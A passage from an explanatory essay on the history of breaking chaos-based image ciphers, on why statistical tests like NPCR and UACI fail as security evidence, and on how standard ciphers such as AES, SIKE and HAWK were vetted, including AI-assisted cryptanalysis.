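Lin and others settled on 400 numbers after running tests, which El Hanouti and colleagues say were only NPCR and UACI. Changing one plain pixel in this cipher changes exactly one cipher pixel, so comparing the encryptions of two pictures that differ by one pixel would give a very low NPCR score. A good score must have come from another comparison, such as a picture against its own encryption.

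Similar methods broke other ciphers. Behnia and others claimed that their cipher based on "composition maps" could withstand differential attacks. Li, Arroyo and Lo (2009), in *Breaking a Chaotic Cryptographic Scheme Based on Composition Maps*, found its masks with six images, each a single shade of grey, and its permutation with three labelled images. Wang, Teng and Qin argued that a colour cipher could resist chosen-plaintext attacks because its mask was sensitive to the key and earlier pixels affected later ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Breaking a novel colour image encryption algorithm based on chaos*, broke it with two images of uniform value and three labelled ones. *Cryptanalysis of a one round chaos-based Substitution Permutation Network* (2012) broke another cipher with six chosen images, starting with one of all zeros and one of all ones.

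### Repairs

Patidar, Pareek and Sud published a colour image cipher in 2009. It combines the picture with a short repeating mask, mixes neighbouring pixels in two passes, one along the rows and one along the columns, and finally applies a long chaotic mask. Every operation is an XOR, and the mixing passes involve no secret. The whole cipher therefore reduces to

$$C = D(M) \oplus X,$$

where $D$ stands for the two mixing passes, which anyone can carry out or reverse, and $X$ depends only on the key. An all-zero image stays all zeros under $D$, so its cipher-image is $X$. As Li, Li and Lo (2009) demonstrated in *Breaking a new substitution-diffusion based image cipher*, that one cipher-image is the equivalent key. Rhouma and others showed that any known image would do instead, because $X = D(M) \oplus C$.

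Patidar and others responded by making the mixing passes depend on the key, and said that the new version was secure against this attack. Li, Li and Lo (2009), in *Breaking a modified substitution-diffusion image cipher*, worked through the change. The repaired cipher brings in a key byte by XOR at each mixing step. Because everything else is also XOR, all these bytes can be collected into one constant at the end:

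$$C = D(M) \oplus X'.$$

Only the constant differs, so the old attack program works on the new cipher unchanged. The designers had noticed that the attack relied on a mixing step without a key, and they added a key to that step. But the key still contributed only a fixed mask, which was the actual weakness. Pareek had co-designed three earlier ciphers, including the one with the 80-bit key, and cryptanalysts had found security defects in all three.

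Attackers can make the same kind of mistake. In 2018, a team broke another cipher with two chosen images and proposed a stronger version. Liu, Li and Hu (2021) broke that version in *Cryptanalyzing two image encryption algorithms based on a first-order time-delay system*.

Some designers tried to avoid reusing the mask by making it depend on the picture. One cipher feeds the entropy of the plain-image into the chaotic map, so that different pictures should get different masks. But Li, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of a Chaotic Image Encryption Algorithm Based on Information Entropy*, point out that entropy doesn't change when pixels move, or when one grey level replaces another throughout the picture, so a huge number of different pictures have the same entropy. They broke a one-round version of the cipher, but the published version has two rounds, so this is weaker evidence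 than the other breaks.

The table compares the designers' claims with the number of images the attacks needed, for pictures of 512 by 512 pixels.

| Cipher | Attack it was supposed to resist | Images needed to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Compound chaotic sequence | Chosen-plaintext | 3 chosen |
| Composition maps | Differential | 9 chosen |
| Colour cipher by Wang and others | Chosen-plaintext | 5 chosen |
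| Hyperchaotic | Known- and chosen-plaintext | 1 known for a few candidates, 2 to settle it |
| Patidar and others, repaired | The attack that broke the original | 1 known |
| Cipher for small computers | Known-plaintext, differential and others | 2 chosen, or 1 small one |

### One attack for a whole family

Each of these attacks exploited details of a particular design, and most published attacks dealt with a single round, so a designer could hope that a better chaotic map or a few more rounds would be enough. In 2019, Chen and colleagues showed that neither change makes any difference for a large family of ciphers, those that move whole pixels and change their values by addition modulo 256, as the toy cipher does.

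Take two images $M_1$ and $M_2$, encrypted under the same key by one round of the basic toy cipher. Subtracting the cipher-images gives

$$C_1(i) - C_2(i) = \big[M_1(w(i)) + K(i)\big] - \big[M_2(w(i)) + K(i)\big] = M_1(w(i)) - M_2(w(i)) \bmod 256.$$

The mask cancels, so the difference between the cipher-images, $\Delta C$, is the difference between the plain-images, $\Delta M$, with its pixels moved. A second round with a new permutation and mask moves the pixels again, and its mask also cancels.

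The version that adds the previous cipher pixel takes one more step. Each cipher pixel is a running total of everything up to that point:

$$C(i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \big[M(w(j)) + K(j)\big] \bmod 256, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta C(i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \Delta M(w(j)) \bmod 256.$$

The mask cancels again, and each output difference is a sum of input differences. Some designers add the previous two cipher pixels instead of one. The sums then have Fibonacci numbers as weights, but they are still sums. For every cipher in the family,

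$$\Delta C = A\,\Delta M \bmod 256,$$

where $A$ is a matrix, a square table of whole numbers, that depends on the key but not on the picture. This relationship is linear, which means that doubling an input difference doubles the output difference, and adding two input differences adds their outputs. Performing one linear operation after another gives a third linear operation. A hundred rounds therefore produce a single matrix $A$, just as one round does. The predictable differences of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the two-round toy cipher are an example.

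Chen and colleagues based a chosen-ciphertext attack on this. The attacker requests the decryption of an all-zero cipher-image and calls the result $M_0$. Next come cipher-images that are zero except for a 1 at a single position $i$. Subtracting $M_0$ from each result gives a difference $D_i$. Any cipher-image $C$ is a sum of these single-pixel images, with the pixel values of $C$ as weights, so by linearity its plain-image is

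$$M = M_0 + \sum_i C(i)\,D_i \bmod 256.$$

For the toy cipher with the previous pixel added, the five decryptions give:

- $M_0 = (251, 126, 179, 6)$
- $D_1 = (255, 0, 1, 0)$
- $D_2 = (1, 0, 0, 255)$
- $D_3 = (0, 255, 0, 1)$
- $D_4 = (0, 1, 0, 0)$

Suppose the attacker intercepts (107, 122, 156, 230). The first plain pixel is $251 + 107 \times 255 + 122 \times 1 = 27{,}658$, which is 10 modulo 256. The others are 200, 30 and 40. The attacker has recovered the picture without working out $w$, $K$ or the secret key.

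This attack is much more demanding than the earlier ones. It needs one chosen cipher-image per pixel plus one more, or 262,145 for a 512 by 512 picture, and someone with the key has to decrypt them all. It is hard to think of a system that would do this for a stranger. However, the computing is manageable, and the number of images doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The attacker can also reuse the decryptions for every later picture encrypted under the same key.

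### Why added complexity did not help

Chen and colleagues list nine ciphers, published between 2009 and 2019, to which the attack applies. Most were promoted for a new chaotic map, a new way of moving pixels, or both. The chaotic map in such a cipher only supplies the numbers in the mask and the permutation. The mask cancels and the permutation becomes part of $A$, so replacing the logistic map with a more chaotic one gives the attacker no extra work. Several of the nine use four rounds, which doesn't prevent the attack either.

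They ran the attack on three of the nine ciphers, using a standard photograph, an X-ray and a CT scan, and recovered all three pictures. For the other six, they argued from the equations. Their argument is least detailed for two ciphers that mix in many neighbouring pixels at once. For these, they say it is reasonable to infer that the same linear structure holds.

Two of the nine took a better approach and added random pixels around the edges of the picture before encrypting it. The same picture then encrypts differently each time, which the chosen-plaintext standard requires. The padding also hinders an attacker who submits chosen pictures, because the attacker cannot control the random pixels. But decryption involves no randomness. The receiver's software recovers the padded picture and cuts off the edges, and the remaining part still depends linearly on the cipher-image. The chosen-ciphertext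 attack therefore still works, though it needs a few more images to cover the edges.

These ciphers lack a nonlinear step. Standard ciphers often use an S-box for this, a fixed table that replaces each value with another so that no simple formula connects input differences to output differences. Li and colleagues noted that the composition-map cipher lacks one.

Mixing XOR with addition breaks the linearity, because addition carries from one binary digit to the next. Zhu's hyperchaotic cipher did this, so the universal attack doesn't cover it, but the protection is weak because carries only go from less significant bits to more significant ones. In a cipher built only from moving pixels, XOR and addition, the lowest bit of every cipher pixel therefore depends only on the lowest bits of the plain pixels. A change to the highest bit of a plain pixel can affect only the highest bits of the cipher-image.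 As Li and colleagues observe about the entropy cipher, this remains true however many rounds the designer adds.

### Fridrich's cipher

Fridrich's 1998 design held up better than many of its successors. In the version analysed in *On the cryptanalysis of Fridrich's chaotic image encryption scheme* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2016), each new pixel depends on the previous one through a fixed nonlinear function, so the universal attack doesn't apply directly. In 2010, Solak and others published a chosen-ciphertext attack that recovers the permutation, which Xie and colleagues call a breakthrough.

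Solak's attack uses only which pixels affect which, not the pixel values. In one round of decryption, each plain pixel depends on two neighbouring cipher pixels. After $r$ rounds, it depends on up to $2^r$. But the plain pixel that the permutation moves to the first position has no earlier neighbour there, so it normally depends on only half as many.

The attacker changes cipher pixels one at a time and records which plain pixels change. The plain pixel affected by the fewest cipher pixels is probably the one that moved to first place. Plain pixels that land next to each other are affected by many of the same cipher pixels, so the attacker can then look for the pixel in second place, and so on to the end.

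Xie and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random permutations of a 32-pixel image. The attack found only the right permutation in 964 cases with two rounds, 867 with three and 571 with four. In most of the four-round failures, it either produced wrong permutations alongside the right one or found nothing. Each step builds on the one before, so an early mistake ruins all the later steps.

Extra rounds did help here, unlike in the linear ciphers, but the results probably exaggerate how much. Xie and colleagues explain that the attack becomes less effective as $2^r$ approaches the number of pixels, and four rounds already link each pixel to as many as 16 of the 32. At the five rounds that Fridrich's patent sets as a minimum, a pixel in a 512 by 512 picture would depend on at most 32 out of 262,144. The attack would still be laborious, because mapping the influences at that size takes roughly as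 many decryptions as there are pixels.

Solak and others also claimed that their method would work easily on the three-dimensional cat-map cipher by Chen, Mao and Chui. Xie and colleagues found it harder because the XOR operations in that cipher can cancel some of the influences. The attack fails if even a few are missing, so the attacker has to try more cipher-images to find them.

### More designs than attacks

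In their study of the colour cipher, Li and colleagues used Web of Science, a database of academic papers, to count papers on chaos-based image ciphers. From 1997 to 2011, more than 400 papers proposed such ciphers, and no more than 150 analysed their security. Li and colleagues blame this lack of scrutiny for the many insecure designs.

These numbers, like the later figure of about 170, are counts of papers, not of broken ciphers. Some designs, including Patidar's, were attacked more than once, and a single paper can cover a whole family of ciphers. Researchers who fail to break a cipher are also less likely to publish, so the published analyses probably make image ciphers look weaker than they are.

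A few people also did much of the work. Chengqing Li, who worked in Hong Kong and later in Hunan, co-wrote the attacks on the compound, composition-map, hyperchaotic, colour and entropy ciphers, and on both versions of Patidar's. Designers in this field could publish a cipher with good test scores and reasonably expect that nobody would get round to attacking it.

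## 2016 to 2026: insecure ciphers built to pass the tests, and the schemes that followed

The attacks proved that a cipher could pass the standard tests and still be weak. But a designer could reply that the tests usually worked and the broken ciphers were exceptions. A more direct check is to run the tests on ciphers that everyone agrees are insecure.

### Bad ciphers with good scores

Preishuber, Hütter and colleagues ran such a check in *Depreciating Motivation and Empirical Security Analysis of Chaos-Based Image and Video Encryption* (2018), extending an experiment that members of the group had published in 2016. In the 2016 version, the researchers encrypted 128 grey-scale pictures of 512 by 512 pixels with each cipher, using 100 random keys for each picture, and averaged the scores. Two of the ciphers were chaotic, and the researchers had made the rest weak on purpose. One chaotic cipher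 only moved pixels with the baker map, and the other also changed their grey levels, as Fridrich's cipher does.

The crudest cipher XORs the picture with a repeating 32-bit key. In one version, it applies the same four key bytes to every run of four pixels, and the picture stays recognisable, yet the NPCR was above 99%. This is expected, because XOR with a byte changes a pixel unless the byte is zero, and a random byte is zero only once in 256 times. The average NPCR should therefore be about 99.6%, the same as for random noise.

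Another weak cipher masks each bit of the picture with the bits that follow it. With a 32-bit key $k_1, \dots, k_{32}$, the plain bit $b_i$ becomes

$$c_i = b_i \oplus (b_{i+1} \oplus k_1) \oplus \dots \oplus (b_{i+32} \oplus k_{32}).$$

The order of XOR operations makes no difference, so all the key bits combine into a single bit, $k_1 \oplus \dots \oplus k_{32}$. For all but the last few bits of the picture, the cipher therefore has only two different keys. The cipher had the best UACI in the experiment, 32.9%, and the best average NPCR. The baker map alone had a UACI below 20%.

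Some tests did better. The chaotic ciphers did well on correlation between neighbouring pixels, with the baker map scoring about 0.003, against 0.04 for the bit-masking cipher with a 256-bit key. The cruder ciphers did worse. The chaotic cipher that changes grey levels also came first on the histogram test, but the baker map on its own leaves the histogram unchanged, so it did worse than the weak ciphers. The tests thus ranked the same ciphers in different orders, which is a problem if they are all supposed to measure security.

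The 2016 experiment had its own limits. It calculated NPCR and UACI between a picture and its encryption, which is the looser use of those scores. It also treated a higher UACI as better. Because it included no strong cipher for comparison, readers couldn't tell what one would have scored on the same pictures.

In their 2018 study, Preishuber and colleagues put four obviously insecure ciphers through at least nine kinds of test, including key sensitivity, resistance to differential attacks and a standard set of randomness tests, according to Li and colleagues' review of that year's work on image ciphers. Preishuber and colleagues concluded that the tests were far from adequate for judging security. They also found no advantage for chaotic ciphers over several versions of AES, in either security or computing effort. Li and colleagues called the study the most striking work of the year, but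 thought the comparison with AES was open to argument.

### Three quarters of a picture without the key

Stanek set out to match the scores of a published cipher with a much worse one. The published cipher, by Dawahdeh, Yaakob and bin Othman, multiplies each block of four pixels by a secret matrix. Its designers supported it with entropy, UACI and a measure of distortion, calculated on a few sample pictures. Stanek pointed out that four secret bytes determine the whole matrix, so an attacker has only about four billion possibilities to try. Worse, a block of four equal pixels comes out unchanged under every key, so a checkerboard with large enough squares encrypts to itself.

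Stanek's own cipher, the Deliberately Weak Cipher, has an 8-bit key $k$ and also works on four pixels at a time:

$$C_i = T\big(P_i \oplus i \oplus (k \oplus \ell(i),\,0,\,0,\,0)\big).$$

Here $P_i$ is the $i$-th block, $i$ is written as four bytes, and $\ell(i)$ is the last of them. $T$ is a fixed scrambling step made from parts of AES. $T$ involves no key, so anyone can undo it, and can also count the blocks and remove $i$ and $\ell(i)$. That gives three of every four pixels exactly, without the key. The fourth pixel is still XORed with $k$, but there are only 256 values of $k$ to try.

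| Picture and test | Published cipher | Deliberately Weak Cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Standard photograph, entropy | 7.9947 | 7.9974 |
| Standard photograph, UACI | 28.20% | 28.12% |
| Checkerboard, entropy | 1.0000 | 7.9979 |
| Checkerboard, UACI | 0% | 50.00% |

The two ciphers score almost the same on the photograph. The checkerboard exposes the published cipher's weakness, so better test pictures would have helped its designers. Such pictures would not have exposed Stanek's cipher, which scores almost exactly what a strong cipher should.

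Stanek only tried to match the three tests that the designers had used. The one-pixel version of NPCR would catch the Deliberately Weak Cipher, because changing a pixel affects only its own block of four. Adding more tests would still not catch every weak cipher. For example, if AES users were restricted to 256 keys from a published list, the output would look as random as that of ordinary AES, but an attacker could try every key in an instant. Stanek makes a similar point about good stream ciphers with drastically shortened keys.

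### Necessary but not sufficient

Stanek concludes that good statistical scores are necessary for a secure cipher but not sufficient. The claim that they are necessary is mostly right. If the histogram of a cipher-image still has the peaks of the original picture, or if neighbouring pixels are still alike, an eavesdropper can learn something about the picture from the cipher-image alone. So a bad score on these tests is a good reason to reject a cipher.

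The one-pixel NPCR test is an exception, because a secure cipher can fail it. A standard stream cipher masks each pixel separately, with a mask made from the key and a number that should be new for each image. If a tester keeps the same key and number and changes one plain pixel, only one cipher pixel changes, and the cipher fails badly. In proper use, the sender never repeats the number, so an attacker never sees such a pair of cipher-images.

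A histogram or correlation test computes a number from an image. That number doesn't depend on whether the attacker knows the algorithm or has matching pairs of original and encrypted images, but security depends on what someone with that knowledge can compute. For example, AES restricted to 256 published keys is worthless, yet it can turn a given photograph into exactly the same cipher-image as AES with its full set of keys, which is secure. Every test on that image must give both ciphers the same score, so raising the pass mark can't separate them.

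Cryptographers already knew this. Li and colleagues remind designers that NIST, the American standards agency, wrote in the abstract of its randomness test suite that "statistical testing cannot serve as a substitute for cryptanalysis". Designers of image ciphers often use that suite.

### A thousand records in a year

The volume of new work did not fall. There were about 1,000 records on image encryption for 2018, and Li and colleagues found about 30 papers from that year that analysed or attacked image ciphers. Chen and colleagues counted about 170 security analyses across all years.

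The largest figure includes more than new ciphers, because the search behind it covered anything on images and encryption, including ways to hide data in encrypted pictures. But if only one record in five proposed a new cipher, that would still be 200 designs in a year, with 30 papers examining them. Attackers also spread their effort unevenly. Four teams independently analysed the same colour cipher, published in 2017. One of the teams also proposed a stronger version, which another then broke.

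Designers kept making large security claims. A claim of $n$ bits means that the best attack should take about $2^n$ steps. In 2019, Essaid and others claimed 279 bits for a colour cipher. In 2024, Teşeleanu's *Security Analysis of an Image Encryption Scheme* showed how to break it with two chosen images, one all black and one with a single non-zero pixel, and put its real security at essentially zero bits. The cipher failed, again, because it reused the same secret values for every picture of a given size. The same year, Teşeleanu's *Chosen Text Attacks Against an Image Encryption* reported a two-query attack on a 2023 cipher whose designers had claimed 149 bits.

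The paper on the 279-bit cipher also lists 20 chaotic ciphers and the attack that broke each one. Going by the years of publication, 14 were broken within two years. The list contains only broken ciphers, so it can't show what share of designs are weak or how long a typical one survives. But the short gaps suggest that most of these attacks did not need later advances in codebreaking or faster computers.

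Researchers have continued to break image and video ciphers. In *Cryptanalysis of image confidentiality scheme based on hybrid chaotic maps*, Khan and Munir describe a cipher that did well on statistical and differential tests but was then broken by a chosen-plaintext attack. In April 2026, Lin, Wei and colleagues broke a widely cited video cipher with known and chosen plaintexts in *Cryptanalysis and Improvement of a Video Cryptosystem via Chaos and S-Box*.

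The video cipher used two features of standard ciphers, an S-box and cipher block chaining, but they did not make it secure. The chaining did not depend on the key, and the S-boxes were fixed and public. Lin and colleagues reconstructed the S-box from the cipher's output and decrypted the video without the key.

### Tests with the names of attacks

Many recent papers have a section on chosen-plaintext attacks, but the designers often just run another statistical test there.

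In one popular test, researchers encrypt an all-black and an all-white picture and check that the results look like noise. *A Low-Complexity 4D Discrete Chaotic System for Secure Image Encryption*, from 2026, takes a noise-like result as confirming "strong resistance against chosen-plaintext attacks". Salaheldin, Zayyan and El-Henawy had already explained why this does not follow in *On Cryptanalysis Techniques in Chaos-based Cryptography* (2024). They passed the test with a linear congruential generator, a simple formula that multiplies the last number by a constant and keeps the remainder after division. Cryptographers have long known that these generators are insecure.

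In their example, the generator's numbers mask the image by XOR, so encrypting an all-black image outputs those numbers. An attacker who knows the divisor needs only two consecutive numbers to work out the multiplier, and then every later number. The toy cipher has the same problem, since the noise it produces from an all-black image, which the designer offers as proof of security, is its secret mask.

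Another version looks at two pictures, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and checks whether

$$P_1 \oplus P_2 = C_1 \oplus C_2.$$

If the equation does not hold, the designers conclude that the cipher resists chosen-plaintext attacks. *Research on Image Encryption with Multi-Level Keys* (2025) applies this check to three standard photographs. *An Ideal Random Number Generator Based on Quantum Fluctuations and Rotating Wheel* (2026) uses a similar check and reports a similarity of 0.012 between the two XOR images.

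The equation holds for a cipher that only XORs every image with the same mask. Almost any other operation, including moving the pixels, makes it fail. The basic toy cipher turns (10, 200, 30, 40) into (107, 15, 34, 74), and an all-zero image into (77, 5, 250, 130). The XOR of the two plain-images is (10, 200, 30, 40), but the XOR of the two cipher-images is (38, 10, 216, 200). The equation therefore fails, and the toy cipher counts as resistant to chosen-plaintext attacks by this standard, even though two chosen images are enough to break it.

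Some designers go back to NPCR and UACI scores. *A 4D hyperchaotic image encryption scheme using Circular Radius–Angle Transformation* cites an NPCR of 99.6113% and a UACI of 33.6682% after a one-pixel change as its evidence of chosen-plaintext resistance. The two-round toy cipher can come just as close to the ideal values even when anyone can predict the differences.

In all these tests, the designer encrypts chosen pictures, as a chosen-plaintext attacker would, but never tries to recover anything from the results. This supports the historical premise that designers judged their ciphers without modelling an attacker, even for papers whose headings suggest otherwise. Not every paper overstates the result. *RGB-D Image Encryption Using a Hyperchaotic System and Quaternion Gyrator Transform*, also from 2026, uses black and white pictures too, but concludes only that obvious statistical features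 of the tested pictures did not survive encryption, which is a fair description of what the test measures.

### Keys that depend on the picture

Other designers have responded to the attacks. *Meaningful ciphertext image encryption via ND-ICNTC chaos and histogram reorganization* attributes many breaks to a mask that does not depend on the picture, which the attackers had also identified as the root cause. It proposes feeding a hash of the picture, a short fingerprint computed from all its pixels, into the chaotic maps.

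The remedy works only if an attacker can't find another picture that leads to the same mask. Wang and others used MD5, which produces a 128-bit hash, but their cipher combined four bytes of it into one, leaving 254 possible starting values for one of its two chaotic maps. The other map's settings did not depend on the picture. Researchers at Heilongjiang University exploited this in *Cryptanalysis of an Image Encryption Algorithm Using DNA Coding and Chaos* (2025). For each starting value, they prepared four almost uniform pictures (1,016 in total), changing one pixel until the hash gave that value. In their test, they recovered all but three pixels of a 256 by 256 photograph using the four pictures that matched its starting value.

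Hosny and others claimed 498 bits for a cipher that uses the sum of all the pixel values to help generate its permutation. Teşeleanu noticed in *Security Analysis of a Color Image Encryption Scheme* that moving pixels leaves their sum unchanged, and that the cipher's only other step is a fixed multiplication anyone can reverse. An attacker can therefore work out the sum from the cipher-image and design labelled pictures with the same sum, which the cipher shuffles in the same way.

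Teşeleanu estimates that for a 12-megapixel picture, the attack takes about $2^{50}$ steps and, in the worst case, 12 million chosen images. An ordinary photograph would need roughly 50,000, because each chosen image in the published procedure can label about 250 pixels. That is still far more than a two-image attack needs, and few real systems would encrypt that many pictures for a stranger. But the attack takes far fewer steps than the $2^{498}$ the designers had promised.

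Repairs have not always helped here either. *Break an enhanced plaintext-related chaotic image encryption algorithm* concerns a cipher that gave a special role to nine pixels of the picture. One team found flaws in it and proposed an improved version, which was then broken using three kinds of specially constructed picture.

A full-length hash would stop an attacker from finding a second picture with the same value, but the receiver needs the hash to decrypt the picture and can't compute it beforehand. Murillo-Escobar, Meranza-Castillón and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this drawback in *Suggested Integral Analysis for Chaos-Based Image Cryptosystems*. The sender must therefore either attach the hash to the cipher-image, where damage in transit could make the picture unrecoverable, or deliver it securely for every picture.

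If the rest of the key stays secret and the cipher is otherwise sound, the attached hash can replace the fresh number used in a standard cipher. The one disadvantage is that identical pictures encrypt identically. The designers who diagnosed the root cause avoid this by adding a hash of the current time, but a random number would have worked as well and been simpler.

### Longer checklists and standard parts

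Murillo-Escobar and colleagues also gave the most organised response to criticism of the tests. They knew of Preishuber and colleagues' finding that the usual measures were insufficient, and blamed the uneven quality of security analysis on a lack of guidelines. They proposed a 20-point framework covering security, cost and implementation, with three new statistical analyses, including a measure of how uniform the histogram is. They state that following the framework "does not guarantee security".

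A common checklist makes papers easier to compare and can catch careless mistakes, such as keys that switch off the chaotic map. But an insecure cipher can pass the extra statistical tests, just as it could pass the old ones. The framework paper also repeats a claim that Preishuber and colleagues had disputed, that AES is unsuitable for images because its diffusion is weak.

Some designers have moved closer to accepted cryptographic practice. *Medical Image Encryption via CSPRNG–HKDF Key Scheduling, Fractional-Order Modified Chen Hyperchaos* starts from a cryptographic random number generator and HKDF, a standard method for deriving several keys from one secret. Its designers also tried an actual known-plaintext attack. Keeping the session secret fixed, they used one picture and its encryption to extract two masks, one by XOR and one by subtraction. They applied each mask to two other cipher-images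 and measured how much of the original pictures it recovered.

This is an improvement, because the test models an attacker trying to recover something. But it covers only attacks the designers picked in advance, like a fixed list of prompts for testing an AI safeguard. The basic toy cipher would survive both of these, because it moves pixels as well as changing them, so a mask taken position by position from one picture doesn't fit another. But an attacker who had read the design would deal with the permutation too.

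*Generative Adversarial Network and Chaotic Map-Based Multi-Layer Medical Image Encryption*, from 2026, generates a new key image as the mask for every picture, so attacks that depend on a reused mask no longer apply. One of the later steps is the same operation as in the toy cipher that adds the previous pixel. A secret neural network produces each key image from 100 random numbers, which the sender must also get to the receiver. But if the sender can safely deliver 100 secret numbers with each picture, the sender could deliver a new AES key instead.

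Using standard parts and fresh secrets does not prove that the whole cipher meets the chosen-plaintext standard. A designer could get such a proof by using an established cipher in a proven mode, assuming the cipher itself is sound, but the chaotic map would then be unnecessary. Stanek recommends standard encryption for images, as for other data, with established lightweight ciphers for small devices.

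### What the field rewards

There is little direct evidence on whether the pressure to publish explains all this. The best evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who complain of a prejudice against cryptanalysis. They say it is unreasonable that people expect whoever breaks a cipher to propose a repair too, because finding a flaw and designing a secure cipher take different skills. They list 13 papers from 2018 that offered such repairs, and say that the repairs failed. They also say that designers ignored published lessons, such as ways to cancel a mask's dependence on the picture.

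This claim comes from experienced attackers, who have an interest in how much journals value their work, and Li and colleagues don't support it with a survey of editors or referees. Later papers fit the pattern. Lin and colleagues offer six improvements to the video cipher, Khan and Munir offer a strengthened version of the cipher they broke, and the Heilongjiang researchers offer a new chaotic map. *Cryptanalysis and design for a family of plaintext-non-delayed chaotic ciphers* (2025) attacks a family of designs and then proposes a replacement that is supposed to withstand various attacks. But attackers may add repairs because they think them useful, not because a journal insists. Teşeleanu's paper on the 279-bit cipher breaks its target without offering a repair.

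## 1997 to 2026: how standard ciphers are attacked before adoption

Unlike image ciphers, standard ciphers are usually chosen through public contests, in which competitors have a direct interest in breaking each other's entries. The organisers allow years for these attacks before they recommend a cipher.

### The contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard

In 1997, NIST began looking for a replacement for DES. It accepted 15 candidate ciphers in 1998 and asked cryptography researchers to help analyse them (NIST, 2001). After the first round of analysis, it kept five: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. The second round closed in May 2000, and NIST chose Rijndael that October. According to NIST's timeline, it published the cipher as AES almost 14 months later, after a 90-day comment period on the draft.

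The designs were public, so attackers did not have to reconstruct them or ask permission. They worked mainly for professional reputation, and those who had entered their own ciphers could also eliminate a competitor.

Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, was attacked on the day it was presented, 20 August 1998. Attendees had not seen it before then, although the other candidates were available before the first conference. *Cryptanalysis of Magenta* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) describes the attack and bears the same date. Schneier (1998), in *Twofish News*, says the attackers wrote it at the conference within hours. Four of the six had helped design rival ciphers, Twofish or Serpent, and Schneier announced the attack in the same message as new results in favour of Twofish.

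Magenta was weak because of how it used its key. The 128-bit version has six rounds and splits the key into halves, $K_1$ and $K_2$, which the rounds use in the order $K_1, K_1, K_2, K_2, K_1, K_1$. An attacker who guesses $K_1$ can undo two rounds at each end, leaving only the middle two. If two blocks enter these middle rounds with the same right half, the XOR of their left halves is the same before and after. A wrong guess of $K_1$ almost never produces this pattern, so the attacker can check the guess without knowing $K_2$.

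About $2^{33}$ known blocks are likely to include a suitable pair. The attacker has to process all of them for each of the $2^{64}$ possible values of $K_1$, which takes about $2^{97}$ steps. A machine doing $10^{18}$ steps a second would need roughly 5,000 years. This is still two billion times less work than trying every key, and a cipher with a 128-bit key is supposed to allow no such shortcut.

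Magenta did not reach the final five. Cryptographers treated an attack that nobody could carry out as a serious defect, whereas designers of image ciphers were claiming hundreds of bits of security for schemes that could be broken with two pictures. The case also shows that a few hours of attention from people who wanted the cipher to fail were worth far more than the designers' own checking. Surviving those few hours, however, would have been only weak evidence that Magenta was secure.

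### Randomness tests and spare rounds

NIST also ran statistical tests on the candidates' output. These were useful for screening, but passing them was little evidence that a cipher was secure. For example, Rijndael cut to three rounds passes such tests but is insecure.

Rijndael encrypts 16 bytes at a time. Suppose an attacker requests the encryption of 256 blocks that are identical except for one byte, which takes each of its 256 possible values once. After three rounds, each output looks random, but the XOR of all 256 outputs is zero in every byte. Random blocks would produce this result with probability $2^{-128}$. More rounds hide the pattern, but the attacker can guess parts of the key used in the last rounds, undo those rounds and check whether the zeros reappear.

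Rijndael's designers described the Square attack on their own cipher. With a 128-bit key, it is faster than trying every key for up to six rounds. Lucks extended it by one round for longer keys in *Attacking Seven Rounds of Rijndael under 192-bit and 256-bit Keys*. The full cipher has ten rounds with a 128-bit key, so the designers had left a margin of four rounds. Extra rounds strengthen Rijndael because each one includes a nonlinear S-box, which the linear image ciphers lacked.

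Attackers have since got through only one of the four spare rounds, not counting methods that are barely faster than trying every key. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had made the best attack of its type on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. At one stage, the earlier attack had to try 256 values and look up each one in a large table. The model found a way to compute a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The attack it improved needs about $2^{105}$ (roughly $4 \times 10^{31}$) chosen plaintexts, so nobody can carry it out even on the shortened cipher.

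Spare rounds mattered much more for LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for small devices. The best previously published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed $2^{98}$ pairs of plaintexts. Anthropic reports a new attack that needs fewer than $2^{30}$ plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, though its researchers have not yet worked out the exact limits. The attack does not break the full cipher, but a designer who had stopped at 13 rounds because nobody could break them would now have a broken cipher.

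### SIKE and HAWK

An entry can also be broken years into a contest. In 2016, NIST began a process to find post-quantum cryptography, methods that should withstand quantum computers. These replace existing public-key methods, which let two people agree on a secret over an open line or sign a message so that others can check who sent it. One entry for agreeing on a secret was SIKE, in which each user's secret is a route between elliptic curves.

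By July 2022, SIKE had been in the contest for more than four years, and NIST had just advanced it to another round. At the end of that month, the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered keys for its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The largest version took less than a day, so longer keys did not fix the problem.

SIKE's users published the curve at the end of their route and also where the route sends certain points of the starting curve, because the other person needs this extra information to arrive at the same secret. Castryck and Decru broke SIKE by combining the extra information with a theorem from 1997. The theorem was older than SIKE, but nobody had noticed that it could be used against it. Finding a route without the extra information still appears to be hard, but SIKE relied on an easier version of that problem.

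Anyone who had adopted SIKE on its own in 2021, citing its record so far, would have had to replace it quickly, and anyone who had recorded their traffic could have read it. The damage was small because NIST had not made SIKE a standard. A waiting period can't guarantee that attackers find every flaw in time, but it limits the harm from those they do find.

HAWK, a post-quantum candidate for digital signatures, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview then found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. HAWK hides its secret in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would permit an attack, and the model found such a symmetry. For a small version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, which an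 ordinary computer can perform. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long for the same security, and short keys were much of its appeal.

The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in lattices. HAWK had survived for two years, but that was evidence about the people who had tried to break it and the tools they had, and both later changed.

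Researchers also have to check AI-generated attacks. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A modest speed-up of an impractical attack is much harder to confirm. The model developed the seven-round AES attack in a week, and two researchers at Anthropic then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

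### What trust in a standard cipher rests on

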